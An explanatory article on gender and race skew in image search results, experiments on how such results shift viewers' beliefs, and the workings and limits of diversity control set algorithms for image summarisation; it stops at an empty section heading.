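# Gender and race representation in image search and summarisation: steering results with diversity control sets

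## Whom do image searches show, and does it affect viewers?

A search engine such as Google Images can match a word like "doctor" to many thousands of pictures, but users mostly see the first page or two, so the engine has to select a few to stand for the rest. Computer scientists use the term image summarisation for choosing a small set of images from a large collection to represent it or to answer a query. When the query is about people, the selection also determines which people the user sees. Since 2013 researchers have repeatedly counted the people in image search results. In most of these counts men outnumbered women, and where researchers also recorded skin tone, light-skinned people far outnumbered dark-skinned people.

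One way to change the selection is to use a diversity control set, a small set of reference images chosen to vary in a given attribute. An algorithm compares candidate images with this set. For example, a control set with equal numbers of women and men can make the results for "engineer" more evenly mixed. These methods deal with socially salient attributes, which are characteristics such as gender, race or skin tone by which people commonly group others and treat them differently. Web images seldom come with information about the identity of the people in them, so researchers work from appearance. Presented gender is the gender that viewers read from a picture, which may differ from the person's own identity. Skin tone is the apparent colour of skin in a picture, rated on a scale, and is not the same as race.

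### How an image search selects pictures

An image search engine collects images in advance and links each one to keywords. Services like Google take these keywords from the web pages on which the images appear (Celis and Keswani, 2019, *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*). When a user types a query, the engine scores each candidate image on how well it fits and shows the highest-scoring images first. The full sorted list is a ranking, and the short set at the top, which is the part most users look at, is a summary.

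Ten nearly identical photographs of the same surgeon may all fit the query "surgeon" and still represent surgeons badly, so many summarisation methods penalise a picture for resembling those already in the set. This removes duplicates but does not guarantee a mix of people, since the pictures can differ in background, pose and lighting and still all show men.

To judge whether two pictures resemble each other, a program needs to turn them into numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image or text, so that similar items lie close together. Word embedding models, for example, place words that often occur together near one another. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) used a word embedding model with 300 numbers per word, built from more than 100 billion words of Google News. A network already trained on large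 photo collections can compute embeddings for pictures.

The usual similarity function, or rule for scoring how alike two items are, is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each embedding has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the products cancel out and the similarity is 0. A value of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. Cosine distance is 1 minus this value, so a small distance means a close match. Celis and Keswani's collection had no keywords to search, so they scored pictures by their similarity to example images of each occupation.

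This arithmetic has no term for gender or skin tone, but both can affect the scores through the data. If eight of ten example pictures of plumbers show men, a picture of a male plumber will tend to resemble more of the examples than a picture of a female plumber does, and so score higher. Word embeddings similarly pick up associations from the text they are trained on. Guilbeault and colleagues measured how far each word lay from a cluster of female words ("woman", "her", "she") and from a matching male cluster. They used the difference to place every social category on a line from female to male, with "aunt" near one end and "uncle" near the other.

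The skew may begin in the websites that a search engine indexes. Guilbeault and colleagues found that the Google images they studied came most often from personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock-photo sites. An engine that indexes such sites faithfully will reproduce any imbalance in them, even if nobody wrote a rule favouring one group. Most of the audits do not establish how much of the imbalance comes from the web and how much from the ranking.

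### Two kinds of skew

Research on skewed image results begins with *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015). Between 26 and 29 July 2013, the researchers downloaded the top 100 Google image results for each of 96 occupations. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to mark whether each picture showed women, men, children or people of unknown gender. Three workers labelled each picture, and the researchers used the majority label.

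The researchers then excluded occupations whose images did not allow a reliable count of women and men. They dropped "firefighter" because most of the pictures showed dark silhouettes in uniform, "hairdresser" because a client was usually in the picture, and "dishwasher" because the results were largely machines. For the remaining 45 occupations, they compared the share of women in the pictures with the share of women in the job, as reported by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Whether workforce shares are the right benchmark is disputed.

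Kay and colleagues distinguished two kinds of skew. Under-representation is a shortage of one group across all occupations. Stereotype exaggeration pushes the results for each occupation further toward whichever gender already dominates it, so a job with 75% men gets results with more than 75% men. Exaggeration can occur without any overall shortage of women.

A curve fitted to the 2013 counts predicts the share of women in the image results for an occupation from their share in the job. For an occupation with 50% women, it predicted about 45% women in the pictures (95% confidence interval 39% to 48%), which indicates under-representation. Exaggeration would give the curve an S shape, with its two ends pulled toward 0% and 100%. An S-shaped curve fitted the data better than the alternative, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06),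 so the counts support exaggeration less firmly than they support under-representation.

In jobs that men dominate, both effects increase the share of pictures that show men. In jobs that women dominate, they roughly cancel, so the results are close to the real proportions.

In the study's best-known result, women made up 11% of the people pictured in search results for "CEO" but 27% of US chief executives, according to the University of Washington's 2015 announcement. Later papers sometimes give these figures as 10% and 28%. The gap was larger for "author", where women were 25% of those pictured and 56% of authors. Women were overrepresented among telemarketers, at 64% of those pictured and 50% of those in the job. For nearly half of the occupations, including engineer and pharmacist, the two shares were within five percentage points of each other, and Kay said the accuracy of the numbers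 had been a surprise.

Counts of men and women in image results don't capture how the pictures portray them. Many of the women in the results for "construction worker" were models in skimpy costumes and hard hats, which Kay and colleagues named the "sexy construction worker problem". They had people rate the top eight pictures of each gender for each occupation on eight adjectives. Pictures of the gender that dominates a job scored higher on "professional", "competent" and "trustworthy" and lower on "inappropriate" and "provocative". It is unclear from the ratings whether the pictures of the other gender were worse or whether the raters judged people in jobs atypical for their gender more harshly.

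### Later counts

Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) used machine vision instead of human labellers to classify gender in more than 10,000 images for 105 occupations. Men were over-represented in most of the jobs. For many jobs, images of women also appeared lower in the results than images of men, and users pay most attention to the top results. In *An Image of Society*, Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021) compared search results with the 2020 US workforce by race as well as gender. They estimated that image results for a field with 50% women would show 42% women. People of colour made up 16% of the people pictured, compared with 22% of the workforce.

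Celis and Keswani ran the most direct test of whether Google's results had changed since 2013. In December 2019 they searched for the same 96 occupations and kept the top 100 results for each. About 620 Mechanical Turk participants each labelled roughly 50 pictures for presented gender and skin tone. Each picture received three labels, and the majority label was used. Agreement between participants was moderate.

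Women had risen from 37% to 45% of Google's results, but an average near parity can hide stereotypes in individual occupations. If women appeared in 95% of the pictures of nurses and 5% of the pictures of engineers, the average would be 50% with both stereotypes intact. Celis and Keswani therefore preferred the anti-stereotypical share, which is the fraction of results showing the gender that is the minority in the occupation searched for, meaning women for engineers and men for nurses. In this example it is 5%. In Google's results it had risen from about 22% to 30%, so some 70% of the pictures still followed the stereotype. Part of that imbalance would remain even if the pictures matched the workforce, since the minority gender by definition holds fewer than half of the jobs.

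There was no earlier figure for skin tone to compare with. Raters labelled the skin tone as fair in 52% of all pictures and dark in 10%, and the rest had no usable label. The imbalance was greater for intersectional groups, which are defined by two or more attributes together. Fair-skinned men made up 27% of all pictures, fair-skinned women 21%, dark-skinned men about 6% and dark-skinned women 3%. For 35 of the 96 occupations, the top 100 results showed no dark-skinned people of the gender that is rarer in the job. Fair-skinned people of the stereotypical gender made up a large part of the results for almost every occupation, and their share did not seem to depend on how many Black people worked in it.

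These counts all cover a limited list of jobs. In August 2020, Guilbeault and colleagues searched for images of all 3,495 social categories in WordNet, a standard database of English words. The categories include roles such as "neighbour" and "friend" as well as occupations. They ran the searches from New York with fresh accounts, so that browsing history could not influence the results, and repeated them from five other cities around the world. This gave 349,500 pictures. Three coders classified each face, from a total of 6,392 coders.

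On a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), where 0 is an even split, the categories averaged 0.14 in images, or about 57% male faces, and 0.03 in Google News text. For the 685 occupations with matching official statistics, the average was 0.15 in images (57% to 58% male) and 0.08 in the workforce (about 54% male). The distortion is modest on average and in the same direction as in Kay's data from seven years earlier.

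Gender skew also appears in searches that don't name an occupation. For *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google for the word "person" in the main local language of 37 countries in August 2021 and of 52 countries that November. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis counted the men and women in the first 100 pictures. Results were about 90% men in Hungary and Turkey, about evenly split in Iceland and Finland, and about 70% women in Belgium. Countries with more gender inequality, as measured by the World Economic Forum's index, tended to have more men in the results. This correlation does not identify the mechanism, but it makes it hard to attribute the skew to a single rule that Google applies everywhere.

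Image searches can also distort gender in combination with other attributes, such as age. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, studied age in the Google pictures from the 2024 paper and in images and videos from other platforms. Women in the pictures appeared younger than men. Part of this gap could come from the coders' perceptions, so the study also checked celebrities whose birth dates are public. In Google Images, the women were on average 5.35 years younger than the men. US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. In the production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year examined, but they appeared younger in Google's pictures. Search results with equal numbers of women and men can therefore still mislead viewers about their ages.

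### How current the figures are

The newest large audit complicates the earlier findings. For *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026) searched Google Images in August 2023 for 84 national legislative chambers in 56 countries, adding the word "person" so that the results would show people instead of buildings. Amazon's face-analysis software then classified the gender of 58,343 people in 6,363 pictures. Women made up 29.2% of the people shown for lower chambers and 28.1% for upper chambers, compared with the 26.7% of parliamentary seats they held worldwide in 2024.

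This evidence suggests that the results show few women because parliaments have few women. Averaging hides errors in both directions. Women's share of the pictures was below their real share for 20 chambers and above it for 21. In the US Senate results, women's share was 5.8 percentage points too low.

A second audit, in March 2024, covered 11 countries. Because a single search can give unusual results, 20 automated users ran each query at the same time from each of 11 locations, collecting 152,098 pictures. Women's share was 22.5% for lower chambers and 27.0% for upper ones. For each additional percentage point of women in a chamber, their share in the pictures was about half a point higher, so the results reflected the differences between countries but understated them.

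This does not overturn the findings on occupations. Search results may well match reality most closely when the query refers to particular, identifiable people. A parliament has a known list of members, whose official portraits are easy to find, whereas a search for "engineer" could return almost any picture of an engineer.

The newest figures here for occupations come from 2020, those for "person" from late 2021 and those for parliaments from March 2024. Google has changed its image software continually over the period, and results drift even without a major change. In the 30 countries that Vlasceanu and Amodio searched twice, the shares of men and women in the results correlated at only 0.60 between searches three months apart. Occupation results in late 2026 may therefore be better or worse than these figures.

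It is also unclear whether occupations are what people search for. In *Perceptions in Pixels*, Gleason and colleagues point out that earlier audits mostly used queries hand-picked by researchers, and they examine real users' image queries instead. Hand-picked queries can establish that a skew exists, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users see it.

### Which results viewers prefer

Kay and colleagues tested whether people like skewed image results before testing whether those results change people's views. They built artificial result pages of eight pictures by reshuffling the real results, with gender mixes ranging from all men to all women. Participants picked one picture to illustrate the occupation in a business presentation and then rated how well the page matched the search term.

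Participants tended to choose pictures of the gender that dominates the job, even when the analysis adjusted for how professional or attractive the pictures looked. They also gave higher ratings to pages with more men in male-dominated jobs and more women in female-dominated ones. They showed no general preference for either gender, and male and female participants gave similar judgments. A search company that tunes its results to user ratings could therefore reinforce stereotypes without intending to.

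Viewers also may not notice the skew. Ulloa and colleagues cite evidence in *Representativeness and face-ism* that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognise gender-biased results.

### Whether pictures change beliefs

Kay and colleagues also ran the first experiment on whether image results affect beliefs. Participants estimated the percentage of women in various US occupations. Two weeks later, they viewed a result page with a manipulated gender mix and gave the estimate again on the next page. Their first estimates were good, explaining about 72% of the variation in the real figures. Their second estimates moved slightly toward the gender mix they had just seen.

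In the regression, the pictures had a weight of about 7% in a participant's second estimate, and the participant's own earlier estimate had a weight of about 80%. The 7% is not a shift of seven percentage points. By the regression equation, someone who first guessed 30% would on average answer about 33% after seeing a page with 25% women and about 37% after a page with 75% women, a difference of about three and a half points before rounding. Participants gave their first estimate two weeks before they saw the pictures, to give them time to forget it, and the experiment did not measure how long the shift lasted.

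Vlasceanu and Amodio chose trades that few Americans have heard of (chandler, draper, peruker and lapidary) so that participants would not already have an idea of who does them. The 130 participants said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job, saw a page of search results with either nine men to every woman or equal numbers, and then answered again. At first they mostly guessed a man. They named a woman 58% of the time after the balanced page and 31% of the time after the male-dominated page. Most of this difference came from the balanced page. The male-dominated page barely changed people's guesses, presumably because they had already assumed a man.

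The participants then chose between a male and a female applicant for the job. Their choices differed by about 24 percentage points between the two conditions. According to the paper's analysis, roughly two thirds of that difference came from the change in participants' beliefs about who typically does the work. A further experiment with 137 people compared pages showing 90% men with pages showing 70% women, and participants' beliefs shifted toward the majority gender. Another, with 128 people, found the same shift and a matching effect on hiring choices.

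These effects are much larger than Kay's, in good part because of the study's design. The trade was unknown to participants, so the page of pictures was nearly all the evidence they had. An employer hiring a real person would know more about the job, and more about the applicant than a portrait shows. The results are best read as an upper range for the effect of a single page of pictures.

People probably know less about who sits in parliament than about who works as a nurse, but more than about who works as a peruker. Rohrbach and colleagues had 607 participants in the United States and Britain look for at least 20 seconds at a mock results page for the House of Representatives or the House of Commons. The page showed either equal numbers of women and men or one woman to nine men. Participants' estimates of women's share of seats were reasonable beforehand. Afterwards, those who had seen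 the male-dominated page guessed about 11 percentage points too low, while those who had seen the balanced page were on average almost exactly right.

That is a strong effect compared with Kay's result. The two pages differed by 40 points in the share of women shown, which would move estimates by less than three points under Kay's weight. Longer exposure and the focus on one institution instead of many jobs may explain some of the difference. The paper also stresses that its male-dominated page was more extreme than the average Google results in its audits, so 11 points is not an estimate of the harm that real results do.

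In a second experiment with 781 Americans, the researchers also varied race. Pages with few non-white politicians lowered participants' estimates of non-white members' share by about 11 points. Pages with few women and few non-white politicians led participants to underestimate how many non-white women sit in the House. A statistical model linked these lower estimates to rating women and non-white candidates as less electable and, except among Republicans, to participants feeling that their own voices counted for less. These links rest on more assumptions than the effect of the pictures on the estimates, because the experiment randomised only the pictures.

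Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) had participants run the searches themselves, which is closer to ordinary use. They recruited a nationally representative US sample, of whom 423 finished. In two groups, each participant looked up 22 occupations and uploaded a description of each, using Google Images in one group and Google News text in the other. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which gender they most associated with an occupation.

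The image group reported stronger gender associations than the text and control groups, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (entirely one gender). The text and control groups did not differ from each other. The gap was far wider for some words. Participants placed "model" at −0.32 after reading text and at −0.62 after looking at pictures. This is partly because text can leave out a person's gender, which a photograph rarely does. But even among participants who uploaded descriptions with an obvious gender, those who used pictures gave stronger ratings than those who used text (0.41 against 0.35).

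The 2025 study repeated the design with 459 participants and asked about age. People who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated the average age in that occupation as 5.46 years lower than people who uploaded a picture of a man. That number overstates the effect of searching, since participants chose their own pictures and their choice may reflect what they already believed. The control group, which had not searched for occupations, guessed ages 2.15 years lower for jobs they thought of as female. Looking up pictures widened this gap by 0.84 years, which is the better measure of the effect of searching. The control group also named older ideal hiring ages for occupations they associated with men.

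### How long the effect lasts

Nearly all of these measurements were taken within minutes of participants seeing the pictures. The exception comes from Guilbeault and colleagues' 2024 experiment, in which participants also took an implicit association test. This timed sorting task measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. Immediately after the search, the image group showed a stronger bias than the control group but did not differ significantly from the text group. Three days later, only the image group still showed a stronger bias than the control group. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because psychologists dispute the test's reliability and its scores varied between their two studies.

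In everyday searching, unlike in an experiment, people see image results repeatedly. Kay and colleagues draw on cultivation theory, developed in television research, which holds that repeated exposure to skewed portrayals gradually shapes what viewers consider normal. This could plausibly explain how a shift of three or four points grows into something larger. But the effect of each page of pictures may also fade before people see the next one, or what they see at work and at home may outweigh it. The longest of these experiments followed participants for three days.

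## How does a diversity control set steer the choice of images?

Celis and Keswani built their control-set method on an older technique for removing repetition from search results. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, started from the problem that the top results for a query often repeat one another, as news stories about the same event do. They proposed maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a rule that builds a list one document at a time. At each step it adds the document D with the highest score:

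score(D) = λ × similarity(D, query) − (1 − λ) × highest similarity between D and any document already in the list

The query term rewards relevance, and the subtracted term penalises redundancy. The parameter λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets the trade-off between them. At λ = 1 the rule gives an ordinary relevance ranking. At λ = 0 it adds whichever retrieved document is least like those already in the list. Carbonell and Goldstein suggested starting with λ at about 0.3 to survey a topic, then rewording the query and raising λ to about 0.7 to focus on the important parts. When they let five undergraduates choose a method for a search task, four chose MMR over standard ranking.

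The rule is still in use. *Not Worth Another Token* (2026) uses it to trim the text that AI research agents collect, and *MS-DPPs* (2025) describes image search in terms of the same kind of trade-off between relevance and diversity.

### Why less repetition need not mean more varied people

Celis and Keswani score images by distance instead of similarity, so from here on a low score is a good one. In that form, MMR adds the image with the lowest value of

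λ × query distance − (1 − λ) × distance to the nearest image already chosen

The redundancy term treats every kind of visual difference alike. In *Generalized People Diversity*, Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with pictures of Gottfried Leibniz writing at a desk, Isaac Newton under an apple tree and the Black American mathematician Katherine Johnson writing at a desk. Suppose a search for "mathematician" has already returned Leibniz, and the other two pictures are both 0.2 from the query. Because the settings differ, Newton's picture might be 0.7 from Leibniz's, while Johnson's is only 0.3 away. With λ = 0.5, Newton scores 0.1 − 0.35 = −0.25 and Johnson scores 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05. MMR adds the picture with the lower score, Newton's, so the results vary in setting but show only white men.

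Whether visual variety brings more diversity of people depends on what else varies in the pictures. Srinivasan and colleagues ran MMR with a general-purpose embedding on the occupation images that Celis and Keswani had collected, where people are often small in the frame or appear as drawings. Raters then compared MMR's top nine pictures with the top nine by relevance alone. The share of queries for which they saw more diversity of people in MMR's pictures was 30.6 percentage points lower than the share for which they saw less. On another collection, where a person fills most of each picture and most of the visual variety is therefore among people, the share for which they saw more was 55.6 points higher.

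### How QS-balanced works

QS-balanced, the simpler of Celis and Keswani's two algorithms, drops the comparison with pictures already chosen. It compares each candidate with the control set instead. The user supplies the control set and decides how many images to show, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Score every image in the collection against the query. Any existing search method can supply this query distance.
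2. Measure the distance from every image to every control image.
3. For each image I and each control image F, combine the two distances: score(I, F) = (1 − α) × query distance of I + α × distance from I to F.
4. Go through the control images in turn. For each one, take the image with the lowest score and add it to the results, unless it is already there.
5. Repeat step 4 until the results are full. If the last round produces more images than there are places left, keep those with the lowest scores.

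The parameter α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1, and a higher α gives more weight to diversity, the opposite of MMR's λ. No step uses a label for gender or skin tone. The algorithm balances the results through its turns, so if half of the control images show women, it looks for pictures that resemble those images in half of its turns. Whether the pictures it finds show women depends on what the distances capture, so Celis and Keswani advise choosing control images that differ in the attribute of interest but are otherwise alike, for instance in background and face position.

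The method runs on top of a search engine and needs only a score for each image from it. For the occupation images, Celis and Keswani used the top ten Google results for each occupation as reference pictures and took an image's average distance to the ten as its query distance. They turned each picture into 4,096 numbers with VGG-16, a neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs, then compressed these lists and took the cosine distance between them. Any gender skew in the ten reference pictures can affect the query distances, so the control set has to work against it.

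### A worked example

Suppose a search must return four of six candidate images. Images a, b and c show men, and d, e and f show women. The control set contains one picture of a man and one of a woman, and α is 0.5, so each score is the average of two distances.

| Image | Shows | Query distance | Distance to male control image | Distance to female control image | Score, male control image | Score, female control image |
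|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | man | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| b | man | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| c | man | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| d | woman | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| e | woman | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| f | woman | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Ranking by relevance alone would select a, b, c and d, three men and one woman. QS-balanced first picks a for the male control image (0.15) and d for the female one (0.35). In the next round, b and c tie at 0.25 for the male control image, and it picks b because b fits the query better. For the female control image, it picks e, which has the lowest remaining score (0.45). The results are a, d, b and e, two men and two women.

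The change makes the results less relevant. Image c drops out although it fits the query better than d or e, and the average query distance of the four images rises from 0.275 to 0.35.

With room for only three pictures, the last place would go to b rather than e, because b has the lower score. Such leftover places tend to go to the group that already fits the query better. They also arise in practice, since Celis and Keswani mostly selected 50 images with control sets of 12 or 24, and neither number divides 50 evenly.

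### Choosing α

At α = 0 the scores are the query distances, so the control set has no influence. At α = 1 the query has no influence, and the images chosen in the example are a, f, c and d. These are still two men and two women, but they include f, the worst match to the query, and the average query distance is 0.45.

A low α can also produce the same results as having no control set. At α = 0.2, a (0.26), b (0.32) and c (0.42) have the lowest scores for the female control image, followed by d (0.44). The men fit the query so much better that their distance from the female control image barely affects the ranking. Both control images lead to the same pictures in the same order, so the algorithm returns a, b, c and d. Equal numbers of women and men in the control set therefore do not guarantee equal numbers in the results.

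Between these cases, the outcome can depend on how a program handles duplicates. At α = 0.4 the algorithm again starts with a and d, then adds b for the male control image. The lowest remaining score for the female control image is now 0.42, for a, which is already in the results. In the pseudocode that Celis and Keswani published, the algorithm then adds nothing for the female control image in that round. It also leaves a on that control image's list, so the same thing happens in every later round. The last place goes to c, and the results show three men and one woman. A program that moved on to the next unused picture would reach e and return two of each. This second version better fits the paper's prose, which describes taking an equal number of images for each control image.

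Celis and Keswani tried a range of values for α. As α rose, a larger share of the pictures went against the stereotype, but the results matched the query less well. They chose 0.5 as a reasonable compromise for their data and expected anyone applying the method to test a range of values too.

### Normalisation and running cost

The example assumes that query and control distances are on the same scale, which may not be true of real distances. The average distance to ten reference pictures usually varies less from image to image than the distance to a single control picture does. If query distances ran from 0.30 to 0.40 and control distances from 0.20 to 0.80, the choice of images at α = 0.5 would depend almost entirely on the control set.

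Celis and Keswani therefore normalise both kinds of distance. They subtract the average over all images from each distance and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the distances spread. A score of −1 then means one standard deviation closer than average for either kind, and α = 0.5 gives the two equal weight. For any one control image, only the division can change the order of the scores, because subtracting the average shifts them all by the same amount. The subtraction matters only when the algorithm compares scores across control images, as it does for leftover places.

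Most of the computation is for the distances between images and control images. These distances do not depend on the query, so a search service can compute them once and store them. For the 9,600 occupation images and a control set of 24, there are 230,400 distances. Each new query then requires only adding the query distances and sorting one list per control image.

Celis and Keswani give the added computing time as the size of the control set, times the logarithm of the number of images, times the time for one comparison. That formula is missing a factor, because every image is compared with every control image, so the time grows in proportion to the number of images, not to its logarithm. This would still be manageable for a large search engine, because such systems usually cut millions of images down to a short list before re-ranking them.

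### Does MMR-balanced use its control set to balance?

Celis and Keswani's other algorithm, MMR-balanced, keeps the redundancy term of MMR and adds a term for the control set. At each step it adds the image with the lowest value of

(1 − α − β) × query distance − β × distance to the nearest image already chosen + α × distance to the nearest control image

They set α and β to 0.33, so the three terms have about equal weight. They estimate that this algorithm is slower than QS-balanced by a factor of about the number of images selected, because at every step it compares the remaining candidates with the images already chosen.

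The control term is an image's distance to the nearest control image, which is the same whether the results so far contain no pictures of men or forty. The formula therefore doesn't support Celis and Keswani's claim that the term discourages the algorithm from choosing several images that match the same control image. In their own proof about this score, they treat the term as a constant that does not depend on the chosen set.

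The appendix gives a more careful argument. Suppose the results already contain an image J that resembles a control image F, and a new candidate also resembles F. The candidate's distances to F and J will be similar, and since one is added and the other subtracted, they partly cancel. This is correct, but the penalty comes from the distance to J, the redundancy term, because the distance to F would be the same if J had never been chosen.

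In the worked example with six candidates, suppose that pictures of the same gender are 0.3 apart, pictures of different genders are 0.8 apart, and all three terms have equal weight, so they can be added. Image a comes first again. Then d scores 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.1, while b and c score 0.2, so d comes next. Each remaining picture now has a chosen picture of its own gender 0.3 away, so the redundancy term is the same for all of them. Images b and c score 0.2 and e scores 0.6, so b and c take the last two places. The results contain three men and one woman. Without the control term, MMR would choose the same four pictures in the same order.

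The redundancy term counts only the nearest chosen picture, so once one woman is among the results, a second woman adds no more novelty than another man. *MUSS* (2025), a paper on selecting items from large collections, compares this original rule with one that adds up the distances to all the chosen items. The summed version did slightly better in its tests, which did not concern gender. In the example, summing would also change the balance. With a, d and b chosen, e has a total distance of 1.9 from them and c has 1.4, which is enough to put e ahead of c for the last place.

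The control term may still help indirectly. It favours images that resemble some control image, so a control set of portraits with plain backgrounds will make the algorithm prefer portraits. Most of the remaining variation among portraits is between people, so the redundancy term can do less to vary the scenery. This could explain why MMR-balanced came close to QS-balanced on gender in Celis and Keswani's experiments, although they did not test it. A simple check would be to run MMR-balanced with a control set of one gender. If the gender balance of the results barely changed, the control set would be acting as a filter for portraits.

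### What diminishing returns guarantee

Celis and Keswani also argue that both algorithms have a property common among summarisation methods, called diminishing returns or submodularity. Let f be a function that gives a value to any set of images. It is submodular if adding an image x to a small set raises the value by at least as much as adding x to a larger set that contains the small one:

f(A + x) − f(A) ≥ f(B + x) − f(B), whenever every image in A is also in B

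Submodularity matters because nobody can try every possible set of 50 images from a collection of thousands. A greedy algorithm, which adds the best next image at each step, is fast but can miss the best set. If f is submodular and monotone (an extra image never lowers its value), the greedy set has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best possible set of the same size.

This guarantee does not hold for MMR. Lin and Bilmes (2011) showed in *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization* that MMR's objective has diminishing returns but is not monotone, because the redundancy penalty can make an extra item reduce the objective's value. MMR-balanced has the same problem. In the example above, b entered the results with a score of 0.2, which counts as a loss because low scores are good. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe a similar limit in *MASCOT*, a method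 for spreading image results across places and times of day. The 63% guarantee holds when their objective rewards spread, but not when they turn that reward into a penalty to concentrate the results.

For QS-balanced, the proof relies on a substitute procedure in which each control image can select only pictures closer to it than to any other control image. The paper states that the two procedures always return the same set, but the worked example contradicts this. At α = 0.2, QS-balanced returns a, b, c and d. The substitute would alternate between the pictures near the male control image and those near the female one, returning two men and two women. Restricting each control image to its own neighbours would make the algorithm balance more reliably, but it would also admit poorer matches.

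Where the 63% guarantee holds, it applies to the value of f, not to the mix of people in the chosen pictures. For example, a function that counts the different backgrounds in a set of pictures is submodular and monotone, but ten pictures of men against ten different backgrounds would get the highest possible value for a set of ten. Diminishing returns favour balance between groups only if f is defined in terms of those groups.

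Lin and Bilmes constructed a function that rewards diversity. It sorts items into clusters, adds up the value of the chosen items in each cluster, takes the square root of each total and adds the roots to give a score. Suppose the results contain one item, worth 4. Adding an item worth 9 from the same cluster brings the score to √13, or about 3.6, while adding an item worth only 4 from a new cluster brings it to 2 + 2 = 4. The less valuable item adds more because its cluster has nothing in the results yet. With women and men as the clusters, the function would favour balanced results, though an item of high enough value from the larger group could still be chosen.

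A stricter solution is to set a minimum and maximum number of items for each group. *Fairness in Streaming Submodular Maximization* (El Halabi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2020) does this because submodular selection can otherwise over-represent or under-represent groups. Its greedy algorithm adds the most valuable item that still leaves room to meet all the minimums. For monotone functions, the result is worth at least half as much as the best set that respects the limits. *Group Fairness in Non-monotone Submodular Maximization* (Yuan and Tang, 2023) extends similar guarantees to non-monotone functions. All these methods need to know which group each image belongs to, so Celis and Keswani designed control sets for collections where that information is missing.

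## How well did control sets work in experiments?

Celis and Keswani tested their two algorithms on a collection of occupation pictures and one of celebrity faces. On both, the control sets brought in more pictures of the gender that a plain relevance ranking tends to leave out, but the results matched the query less well. The headline figure overstates the gain for occupations, because most of it came from showing more men in jobs that women dominate.

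### The two collections

The first collection is the 9,600 Google pictures from their 2019 audit of occupations. For each occupation, the algorithms selected 50 pictures from the whole pool, not just from the 100 Google had returned for that job. A result for "CEO" could therefore be a picture Google had returned for "financial analyst".

The second, CelebA, is a public collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, with labels for facial attributes such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". Celis and Keswani used 37 of these attributes as queries. They trained a classifier on 90% of the pictures to recognise the attributes, used its output as the relevance score, and ran the searches on the remaining 19,962 pictures. Accuracy here is the share of results that have the attribute. CelebA has a label for whether the person is male but none for skin tone.

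The researchers tried four control sets on each collection. For occupations, they picked two sets of 12 pictures by hand from Google results outside the collection. They drew the other two, of 24 pictures each, at random from the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which contains official portraits of parliamentarians from several countries. These two sets had equal numbers of women and men and of each skin tone. For CelebA, they sampled two sets of 8 and two of 24 from the training pictures, half of them labelled "male".

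### The rival methods

Two of the comparison methods reduce repetition without using gender information. One is MMR, and the other takes roughly the 150 most relevant images and looks for the 50 whose embeddings differ most from one another, as measured by a determinant.

Two other methods use an existing gender classifier. The simpler one takes the 25 most relevant pictures the classifier marks as male and the 25 most relevant it marks as female. The other uses the predicted genders as clusters in Lin and Bilmes's square-root reward. Celis and Keswani also tested the two extremes of their own method, relevance alone (α = 0) and the control set alone (α = 1).

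The table shows averages over all queries for the top 50 pictures. For occupations, similarity to the query is the average cosine similarity to ten reference pictures of the job.

| Method | Occupations: anti-stereotypical share | Occupations: dark-skinned people | Occupations: similarity to query | CelebA: anti-stereotypical share | CelebA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QS-balanced | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
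| MMR-balanced | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Google's own results | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.48 | – | – |
| Relevance alone | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Control set alone | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| MMR | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| Determinant | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Classifier, equal halves | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Classifier, square-root reward | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

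The shares for occupations leave out pictures without a usable label, which are common. Mehrotra and Celis (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, counted 3,401 pictures of men, 2,424 of women and 3,775 with no gender label in the same collection. Women are 25% of all the pictures but 42% of those with a gender label. The 45% that Celis and Keswani give for Google is slightly higher, probably because it is an average over occupations, in which a job with few labelled pictures counts as much as any other. If a method's 50 results contain labelled pictures at the same rate as the collection, about 30 of them enter the calculation, but Celis and Keswani do not give the actual number.

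### Results for occupations

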